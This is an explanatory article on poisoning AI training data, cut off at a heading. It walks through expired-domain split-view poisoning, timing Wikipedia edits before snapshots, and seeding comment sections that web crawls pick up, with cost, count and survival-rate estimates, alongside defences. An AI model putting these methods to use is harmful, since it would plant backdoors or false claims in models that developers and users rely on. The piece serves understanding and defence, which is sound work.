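# Training-data poisoning through public datasets, uploaded training files and reward data

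## How training data reaches a model and what poisoning means

Training-data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the real word more likely. Developers don't write the model's behaviour by hand. The model learns it from the text, so anyone who supplies some of that text can influence the behaviour, and developers take text from many people they have never met.

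The attacker doesn't need to break into anything. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates data poisoning, where an adversary controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the adversary tampers with the model's weights, for example by publishing a doctored model for others to build on. What a data poisoner can achieve depends a good deal on which data they reach and when in training it is used.

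### From web crawl to assistant

Olmo 3, a family of language models, is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of its training. Many developers publish only the finished weights, or neither weights nor data. The Olmo 3 models are small (7 and 32 billion weights), and commercial pipelines surely differ in detail, but the order of the stages is common.

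In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text came from Common Crawl (a public archive of copied web pages), code on GitHub, academic PDFs collected by the institute's own crawler, mathematics pages and papers, and a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The suppliers are website owners, programmers, scholars and volunteer editors, most of whom don't know they are supplying training data. An even wider group could alter the data, including site owners, anyone who buys a site's domain after it lapses, and anyone with an account on a wiki or code-hosting site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) adds people who post on pages owned by others,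 a route it calls third-party content injection.

Developers filter and deduplicate web data before training, so a page on the web may never reach the training set. Of the 238 million PDFs that the Olmo crawler gathered, 108 million remained after text extraction and cleaning. But selection can also help an attacker. The Olmo team included up to seven copies of the web text that its quality classifier rated highest, so a well-written poisoned page that passed the filters might appear several times in the training data.

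The team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, a stage it calls midtraining, followed by a shorter stage to accustom the model to long documents. Much of the midtraining text is synthetic, meaning that another language model wrote it. Some of it is still based on text written by the public, including 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers made from Reddit posts and 3 billion tokens derived from Wikipedia. A false claim presumably survives such rewriting more easily than an exact string of characters.

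At this point the model continues text but makes a poor assistant. The later stages that turn it into one are called post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example prompts, each paired with the desired response. In OpenAI's InstructGPT, the older recipe that NIST uses as its illustration, people supplied the example responses. The Olmo 3 team used datasets that others had already published and added synthetic examples. So the people who could alter this data include paid annotators and anyone whose uploaded dataset a developer decides to download. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that an adversary could infiltrate the outside contractors who write such data, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less. When a company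 sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads the training file and so controls all of it.

Preference training comes next. It uses preference data, which are pairs of answers to one prompt with a label for the better of the two. The labels may come from paid annotators, users or another model. Reinforcement learning comes last. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a model that has learned from people's preferences. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on an earlier model of the Olmo family, describes the alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule scores the answers, for example by checking whether they match the known solution. Olmo 3's last stage extends this idea to code and general chat. Whoever rates the answers, or supplies the problems and their answer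 keys, influences what the model learns to do.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that a stranger can reach pretraining by putting text on the web, whereas attacks on later stages assume access that ordinary web users lack. Ordinary web users do lack access to a contractor's workforce, but the claim seems too strong for public datasets, which anyone may upload, and for fine-tuning services, which anyone with an account may use.

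The stages also differ in how much training a developer must repeat after a mistake. For the 32-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for pretraining and the two stages after it, and about nine for all of post-training. They estimate the total cost at $2.75 million. A developer who discovers poison in the preference data can go back to the pretrained model and redo the last few days of training, but one who discovers it in the web corpus may have to start over.

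### How comparisons turn into a score

A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Its training rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(*x*, A)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, A)) + exp(*r*(*x*, B))]

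Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the formula but drops the second model. It replaces *r* with β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)], where π is the probability that the assistant being trained assigns to the answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage began, and β is a constant. Raising the probability of the recorded choices then directly widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning.

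Both methods depend only on the difference between the two answers. Swapping the labels on a pair pushes the model in the opposite direction, and a malicious label enters the formula in the same way as an honest one.

### Triggers, rates and counts

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a whole context. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list triggers that range from single tokens to long templates, topics and a change of language. They suggest thinking of a trigger more as a condition than as a fixed string.

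In an invented example, an olive oil seller wants cooking assistants to recommend his brand whenever a user mentions a certain holiday village, so he publishes 200 recipe pages that mention the brand and the village together. A developer's crawl collects all 200 pages in a dataset of one million documents. The poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, is 200. The poison rate, the poisoned share of the training data, is 0.02% of documents. If his pages were half as long as the average page, the rate would be 0.01% of tokens, so a rate means little unless one knows what it is a share of. In preference data, it is normally a share of comparisons. Two years later, the developer trains a bigger model on 100 million documents, including the same 200 pages. The poison count is still 200, but the poison rate has fallen to 0.0002% of documents.

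If success depends on the rate of poisoned pages in the training data, the seller now needs 20,000 pages, a hundred times as many as before. If it depends on the count, the pages he already has are still enough.

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size they tried, up to 13 billion weights. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models normally train on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison. For Olmo 3's pretraining run, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, more than most attackers could hope to plant.

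The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the seller's brand appears in 90 of 100 answers to prompts that mention the village, the rate is 90%. Establishing a backdoor also requires testing prompts that don't mention the village. If the brand appears in 85 of 100 of those answers too, the model has a general bias towards it rather than a backdoor. Careful researchers report both rates, and some add a third for inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it.

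### What the attacker wants

The simplest poisoning attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. An attacker who controls the labels can do this by flipping them. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with backdoors, which don't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Developers tend to notice a broad drop in accuracy because they already monitor performance, but a backdoored model can pass the usual tests because those tests don't contain the trigger.

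According to NIST, a backdoor requires the attacker to control the input at the moment of use as well as the training data, since someone has to put the trigger in the input. The olive-oil seller avoids having to do this by choosing a trigger that holidaymakers will type anyway. An attacker with a secret phrase must deliver it, either as a user or through a document that the model will read.

An attacker can make a model repeat a false claim without using a trigger. The aim is for anyone who asks an ordinary question about a product, person or event to get the attacker's version. This resembles what NIST calls targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on chosen queries and leaves the rest unchanged. A developer has no hidden phrase to search for and must instead find one false claim among everything the model learned from the web, which includes honest mistakes.

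Some attackers want to remove a model's refusals. Post-training teaches assistants to decline harmful requests, and further training can undo this, either everywhere or only when a trigger is present (in which case the result is also a backdoor). The survey of fine-tuning by Li and colleagues treats a general loss of refusals as one form of safety alignment drift, which also covers models that begin to refuse harmless requests. In their own experiments, entirely benign training examples could weaken the refusals of models that had already learned to follow instructions. A customer whose fine-tuned model has stopped refusing may therefore have poisoned it, or may only have trained it on harmless data such as customer-service transcripts. Only deliberate changes count as poisoning, and intent can't be determined from the model's weights.

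Terminology is unsettled for cases where a customer deliberately removes a model's refusals through a fine-tuning service. NIST classifies this as control of the model, not control of the data, because the service lets the customer change the weights, even though the customer does so by uploading data.

### Spam filters, support vector machines and stop signs

Data poisoning is older than language models. NIST traces the first known attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to discard legitimate mail. Work on support vector machines, which classify by drawing a boundary between two groups of examples, treated poisoning as the optimization problem of finding the training points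 that most increase the classifier's error. These attacks all aimed to cause general damage. Backdoors arrived in 2017 with BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into that class. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known version, stickers on stop signs, and counts it as the first poisoning of a deep neural network. Later researchers planted backdoors without changing the labels, but needed more poisoned examples.

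### Poisoning and prompt injection

Poisoning changes a model's weights, whereas prompt injection leaves them unchanged and places the attacker's instructions in the text that a finished model reads. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts those instructions in a web page or document that an assistant may later open for someone else. Prompt injection works because, as NIST explains, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can treat a sentence in a retrieved page as an instruction from the user.

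Search results can mislead a model even when they contain no instructions. If an assistant finds a page with a false claim and repeats it, the answer is wrong and the model's weights don't change. Some researchers also use "poisoning" to mean planting bad documents in a collection that a model searches, but the remedies are very different. An operator can keep a bad page out of later answers by blocking it, whereas deleting a page doesn't correct models that have already trained on it.

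The same web page can reach a model through both training and search. A crawler might copy a page containing a false claim into a pretraining corpus in the spring, and a search tool might fetch that page during a conversation in the autumn. A user who sees the claim can't tell which route produced it. A rough test is to ask again in a fresh conversation with search switched off. If the claim comes back, the model has probably learned it.

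## Buying expired domains and editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

An attacker who puts a page on the web can't be sure it will end up in a training set. Earlier research mostly avoided this problem by assuming the attacker could already edit the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an outsider with little money to guarantee that chosen content gets in. One would have worked against all ten image datasets they examined, and the other against Wikipedia. The study appeared online in 2023 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, and its measurements date from 2022 and 2023.

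### Split-view poisoning

A dataset of several hundred million pictures is expensive to store, and the pictures belong to other people. LAION, a non-profit whose datasets helped train the image generator Stable Diffusion, therefore shares a list with each picture's web address and caption. LAION explains in *Questions, answered* that it discarded the pictures after processing them, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original sites.

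Suppose a kennel club posts a photo of a spaniel in 2016, a curator adds the photo's address and caption to a dataset in 2021, and the club folds a year later and stops paying for its domain name. Domain names are rented, so a stranger can register this one and put a different picture at the same address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the stranger's picture with the spaniel caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the downloader see different things at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses to the list, but doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

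To measure how many pictures were exposed, the team looked up every domain on the ten lists in May and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also selling it. They left out domains held by squatters, which cost more and take longer to buy. Then they ranked the buyable domains by pictures per dollar and worked out what $1,000 would buy. The last two columns give minimums.

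| Dataset | Pictures | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 60,000 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

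Across all ten datasets, the buyable share ranges from 0.01% to 0.61% in the study's table but from 0.02% to 0.79% in its text, perhaps because the team updated the prices in between. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

Older lists tend to contain more expired domains, though even new lists have some. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting it, which gave domains time to expire. LAION-400M left even more time because it was drawn from pages crawled between 2014 and 2021.

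The attack matters mainly if people are still downloading these datasets. To check, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received over a year, about 15 million a month. To exclude web crawlers and other visitors who weren't downloading a dataset, the team counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on the six domains, including some from each, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed pictures. For Conceptual Captions 3M, this cut the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64. The team reports more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, because the test misses people who split a download across several machines.

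The team did not poison any of these downloads. Their server returned "not found" for every image request, which is what a downloader would have received from the lapsed domain. They also put a notice on each site offering to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody asked for one back.

They also searched Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, to check whether someone else had already used the method. They found one such domain, in Conceptual Captions 3M, and a squatter was using it to show an advertisement. This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked either dataset on a large scale by August 2022, but it is weaker for LAION-400M, where roughly 183 million pictures had changed and the team could inspect only a sample of a few thousand domains.

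### Whether so few pictures can change a model

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect in their own offline copy of LAION-400M. They picked ten pictures and chose a wrong label for each, such as "apple". They put each picture beside 1,000 captions containing its wrong label, using only domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, on this data. The model gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label chosen for them. In a second test, they placed ten harmless pictures beside captions that LAION had tagged as unsafe, and nine of the pictures set off the filter that Stable Diffusion used to block sexual images.

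A thousand pictures is 0.00025% of the dataset, about a fortieth of what $60 buys, but the attacker also needs suitable captions and so can't just buy the cheapest domains. The success rates are rough because they come from ten pictures each and a single training run of a small, old model. The more recent finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 documents can poison language models of quite different sizes also suggests that an attacker needs few poisoned examples.

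### Frontrunning poisoning

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers train on complete copies published by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia. At the time of the study, the foundation began a new copy of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently. Developers can use a copy for years. The one in Olmo 3's training data dates from March 2023, more than two years before the model came out.

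An attacker therefore wants to edit an article just before the snapshot program reaches it, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. The program took nearly a day to cover English Wikipedia, but it worked in a regular order and at a steady pace, so the team could predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes in most cases. From 18 months of edit history, they also estimated that about 32% of reverted edits had lasted more than an hour.

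They combined the two estimates as follows:

share of articles poisoned = average over all articles of [edit made in time: 1 or 0] × [1 − probability that someone reverts it before the copy]

An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article late enough that editors have little time to notice the change, but early enough for the snapshot to include it. With the best timing, an attacker could poison an estimated 6.5% of English articles.

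The 6.5% figure assumes that the attacker edits every Wikipedia article once, unhindered by the limits on editing speed and the bans that would stop such a campaign. The team acknowledges this, and also that they chose the best timing with hindsight. Their other choices underestimate the attack, because they took the end of every uncertain time interval that was less favourable to the attacker and allowed only one attempt per article. It seems more useful to read 6.5% as a cautious estimate of the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. That estimate still assumes the attacker's edits look like ordinary vandalism, and a plausible false date in a rarely edited article might survive much longer.

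Smaller Wikipedia editions were often more exposed because copying them takes less time and is therefore easier to predict. Of 35 other languages, 22 were more exposed than English. The median exposure was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

The estimate has never been tested in practice, because the team judged that editing Wikipedia would harm its editors and made no edits. How much the estimate matters to a developer also depends on how much of their training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but it makes up only a small share of a modern pretraining corpus.

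### Checking every picture against a hash

The team notified Wikimedia and the maintainers of all ten datasets, and proposed a defence against each attack. For split-view poisoning they recommended an integrity check. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short number, which changes completely if a single pixel changes. The curator records the hash of each picture in the list, and the downloading program computes it again and discards any picture that doesn't match, so a substituted picture has practically no chance of passing the check.

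Checking hashes can reject harmless pictures, because websites often shrink pictures, crop them or save them in another format, and each of these changes the hash. The team had kept the original Conceptual Captions 3M pictures from 2018 and compared them with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

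A perceptual hash avoids most of these false alarms because it changes little when a picture is resized or compressed. But an attacker can construct a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a real defence.

Even an exact match proves only that the picture hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash. LAION (2024) says it computed its hashes in March 2023, in response to the study. LAION had assembled the dataset in 2022, so if it had to download the pictures again to compute the hashes, any picture swapped in the meantime would pass the check.

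### Who adopted the hashes

According to the study, six of the ten datasets gained SHA-256 hashes after the warning: the two Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. (LAION itself mentions MD5 and SHA1, which are older functions.) PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check them. COYO-700M had only a perceptual hash, and the sample entry on Hugging Face's *COYO-700M* page still showed no other kind in 2024.

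Publishing hashes only protects people who check them. About three quarters of the requests to the team's domains came from one free program, img2dataset, and the team added a hash check to it that is off by default. In the documentation on the program's download page, PyPI's *img2dataset*, its author Romain Beaumont recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the pictures it rejects are still good. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, nobody changed the program's code between August 2024 and April 2025.

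Reviewers for the 2024 conference objected that the attack works only where people skip a standard precaution. Carlini and colleagues replied that people do skip it, and have a reason to, since checking hashes would have cut Conceptual Captions 3M to a third of its size. They added that LAION made its hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Both sides seem right. The weakness is old and has a known remedy, but the remedy discards enough data that a developer who has never seen an attack will be tempted not to use it.

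Three datasets released in 2023, after the study was online, had no hashes. But Gadre and colleagues included a SHA-256 hash for every picture in another new dataset, CommonPool, which lists 12.8 billion captioned pictures. Their paper, *DataComp* (2023), describes the hashes as a "safeguard for data poisoning".

People still share datasets as lists of links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets, including half a million in October 2024. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found links to child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION could check the hashes from 2023 against lists kept by child-protection organisations and remove matching links without opening them. In May 2026, LAION was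 still offering an English part of this version to users who agree to share their contact details, and Hugging Face had counted 1,781 downloads in the past month. These counts are for the lists, so they can't be compared with the 800 downloads in the study, and they don't show how many users then downloaded the images or turned on the hash check.

### Shuffling or delaying the snapshot

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the official copy when Wikimedia publishes it. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit and would have to keep a malicious edit in place for most of the day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the team calculates that spreading the copying evenly over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90%, of articles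 from a malicious edit.

The remaining 10% is more than the 6.5% that the attack achieves against the predictable order because the 6.5% is a deliberate underestimate, while the 10% comes from a simple average. Random order should help, since the attacker can't wait until the last minute, but one can't tell from these figures how much.

The other proposal is to delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that is reverted from 50% to 90%. This looks like the better defence, and a day's delay would barely affect a developer. But it still relies on someone noticing the edit. An attacker could choose a neglected article or a language edition with few moderators, or make a change that looks correct to a human reader.

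Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Carlini and colleagues report no change to the copying procedure, and it is unclear whether Wikimedia has made one since.

Neither defence is easy to apply to Common Crawl's archive of web pages, because an ordinary web page has no trusted original to check a hash against and no editors watching for bad changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, so an attacker would have to control many sites. They leave the details to future work.

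## Public comments that end up in web-crawl datasets

Many blogs and news sites let strangers post comments for free, whereas buying lapsed domains costs money and Wikipedia's editors undo most bad edits. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf and colleagues estimate how often such comments would end up in a pretraining corpus. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that an outsider could alter a dataset's sources, but had not checked whether the altered material would survive the cleaning that developers do before training.

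Graf and colleagues simulated the insertion instead of posting on real websites, and processed the pages with the published tools that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. They also set up a private WordPress site with default settings, which let anyone comment without an account, and confirmed that a comment there appeared in both the captured page and the text extracted from it.

### The HalfLife estimate

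The team calls its method HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities, where the second and third apply only to what got through the step before:

P(inclusion) = P(injectable) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

A page is injectable if it has a comment section that an attacker could use. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% met this condition. Text extraction, which turns a page's code into plain text and tries to drop menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of comments. Filtering then kept 5.5% of the pages. So

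0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, but it is small beside the other uncertainties.

A larger count from the same study provides a check on the first factor. In 100 files of Common Crawl's December 2025 archive, the team found 372,883 pages with a comment system, 85% of them using WordPress, but only 84,429 accepted comments without an account. According to *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025), the full archive holds 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 such files, so 100 files should hold about 2.16 million. The pages that accepted comments without an account are therefore about 3.9% of the total, close to the 3.4% in the estimate.

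An attacker would choose pages deliberately. One who comments only on injectable pages can ignore the first factor, so each comment has a 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 4% chance of getting through. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were sufficient for a backdoor. To get that many through, the attacker would have to comment on about 250 / 0.0395 ≈ 6,300 pages, compared with about 186,000 if the pages were drawn at random from the crawl.

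Someone with spamming software could probably post six thousand comments easily, but the number needed must be higher. HalfLife starts from pages that a crawler has already collected, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that a site may have spam defences that don't show in the page's code. If spam filters and moderators removed nine comments in ten before the crawler arrived, the attacker would need 63,000 pages.

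### What the filters removed

The full-scale figures that Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3's web data show where pages drop out.

| Stage | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from 104 crawls | | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | Blocked sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
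| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-identical copies | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Long passages that recur across the collection | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality score | Mostly lower-scoring pages | 3.15 billion |

The first filter keeps about 15% of documents, and the final selection keeps about a third of what reaches it. Together they keep about 5%, nearly the same as the 5.5% for pages with comments, so the filters don't seem to treat those pages much differently from others.

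Deduplication had no effect in Graf and colleagues' sample, but at full scale it removed 75% of the documents that reached it. This difference may not be a serious flaw in the estimate, because much of the duplication comes from Common Crawl revisiting the same pages, and deduplication still keeps one copy of each. Among near-identical copies, the Olmo team kept the most recent, which is the most likely to contain a new comment. However, deduplication does hinder an attacker who pastes the same long text on many pages.

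None of these stages examines a comment separately from its page. The quality classifier scores the whole document, and a two-sentence comment under a good article presumably barely changes the score. This would also explain why comments didn't survive significantly more often after the team had a language model revise them over several rounds.

The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, so it isn't directly comparable to a source's share of the finished corpus. If pages with open comment sections pass the filters at the same rate as other pages, they should make up about 3.4% × 71.9% ≈ 2.4% of the web pages that remain after filtering. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.07% of the documents in Olmo's filtered pool.

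### Other developers' filters

All of this comes from one open pipeline, and another developer's pipeline might remove comments at the first step. The Olmo team extracted text with Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, whose documentation lists a setting for whether comment sections count as main content. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a German academic web corpus built with a different extractor that had comments switched off. Excluding comments prevents most poisoning by this route, but it also removes any useful discussion they contained.

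The choice of text extractor changes which web pages survive filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three popular extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one.

Filters differ at least as much. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested reproductions of three public pipelines on text from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds fluent but deliberately wrong pages to AI crawlers. The pipeline behind the DCLM dataset kept 0.1% of the text, FineWeb's 13.0% and C4's 50.8%. These percentages don't transfer to HalfLife, because the test used whole pages of poison rather than comments on honest pages. But a spread this wide makes it hard to treat 5.5% as typical.

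The filters rejected most of the text on these pages because its format resembled technical documentation, not because it was false. FineWeb's filters rejected real documentation even more often. Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poison from published attacks. Each set passed the filters at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for the same material without the poison.

Researchers found one page from a crawler trap, a website that generates endless nonsense to waste a crawler's time, in the released FineWeb dataset. Common Crawl had stored 36 of the trap's pages in two of the crawls behind FineWeb. The researchers' reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of such pages, which predicts about one of the 36, so running known text through published filters seems a reasonable way to estimate how much of it a dataset will include. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*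 (2026) also reports finding material from Russian and Chinese influence operations in Common Crawl's archive.

Zhang and colleagues note that AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store, so outsiders can't make the same estimate for the largest commercial models. Neither study tested a proprietary pipeline.

### Why advertisements don't get in

Buying ads is unlikely to get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, even though an ad network will put that text on thousands of sites without the owners approving each ad. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When someone opens a page, a script runs an auction and fills the slot with the winning ad, but Common Crawl saves the page without running its scripts.

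Some crawlers run a page's scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most ad slots then filled, but 76% of them held an iframe, a separate document from another site displayed inside the page. Browsers keep an iframe's contents apart from the surrounding page, so a crawler that copies the page's text doesn't pick up the ad. Another 5.6% of slots contained text in the page itself, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray bits of script, not text from advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles and ads that a site's owner places by hand, which may well end up in the crawled text but are harder to buy in bulk.

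### What rewriting does to poison

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison. They took pages that had passed every filter, inserted one of four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Aim of the poison | Pages | What had to survive | Survived |
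|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger | 310 | The verbatim repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Belief that one brand is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

In the third case, the harmful content survived on 70% of pages, but almost always without the trigger. A model trained on the resulting data might learn something undesirable, but it couldn't learn the intended backdoor from pages without the trigger.

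Rewriting the text with a model is a fairly good defence against backdoors that depend on a fixed string, because it can change the string, but it is a poor defence against misinformation. The model is meant to preserve the meaning of the text, so it restates any false claims in different words. These results come from one model and one instruction, and a developer who also asked the model to check facts might do better.

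### Training on poisoned comments

The team used claims in its training experiment because claims survive rewriting and triggers mostly don't. It trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on data containing short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. Because there is no trigger, the team measured how often the model preferred the favoured name rather than an attack success rate. It judged preference by the probabilities the model assigned to competing answers. Clean models preferred the favoured name 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs. The last column divides the effect after supervised fine-tuning by the effect before it.

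| Weights | Pretrained: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Fine-tuned: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Effect left at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 14% |

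The pretrained models clearly learned the claims. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, the highest poison rate raised the preference from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples then removed most of the shift, especially in the two largest models. In those two, a shift of two or three points remains at most poison rates, and a hundred times more poison doesn't reliably increase it. With only three pairs of names, some of that may be noise.

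The figures in the table also come from poison formatted as a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant, which would look odd under a blog post. Poison without the labels, which looks more like a real comment, shifted the pretrained models about as much, but the effect was less lasting. At 1.3 billion weights, no measurable effect remained after fine-tuning (−0.3 points at the highest rate). The largest model here is about a twenty-fifth the size of the larger Olmo 3, and it is unknown whether the trend continues at that scale.

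The estimate of 6,300 comments applies only to backdoors, because it is based on the 250 figure for those attacks. The study's training runs on changing a model's beliefs instead set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, even 0.001% is 59 million tokens. At 60 tokens per comment, about a million comments would have to survive. An attacker would need to post on some 25 million pages to achieve that, roughly a third of the injectable pages in the December 2025 crawl.

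The attacker would need far fewer poisoned comments if their number matters more than their share of the training text. There is a hint of this in the table, where the effect of 0.001% poisoning on pretrained models rises from 3.0 to 11.2 points with model size. The larger models had more training text, so they were probably trained on more poisoned comments at that rate. But larger models also tend to memorize more of their training text, and these runs can't separate the two explanations.

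## The 250-document experiments

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. It was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained language models of very different sizes from scratch and gave each the same few hundred poisoned documents. The amount of clean text grew with the model, so the number of poisoned documents stayed fixed while their share fell.

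### Seventy-two training runs

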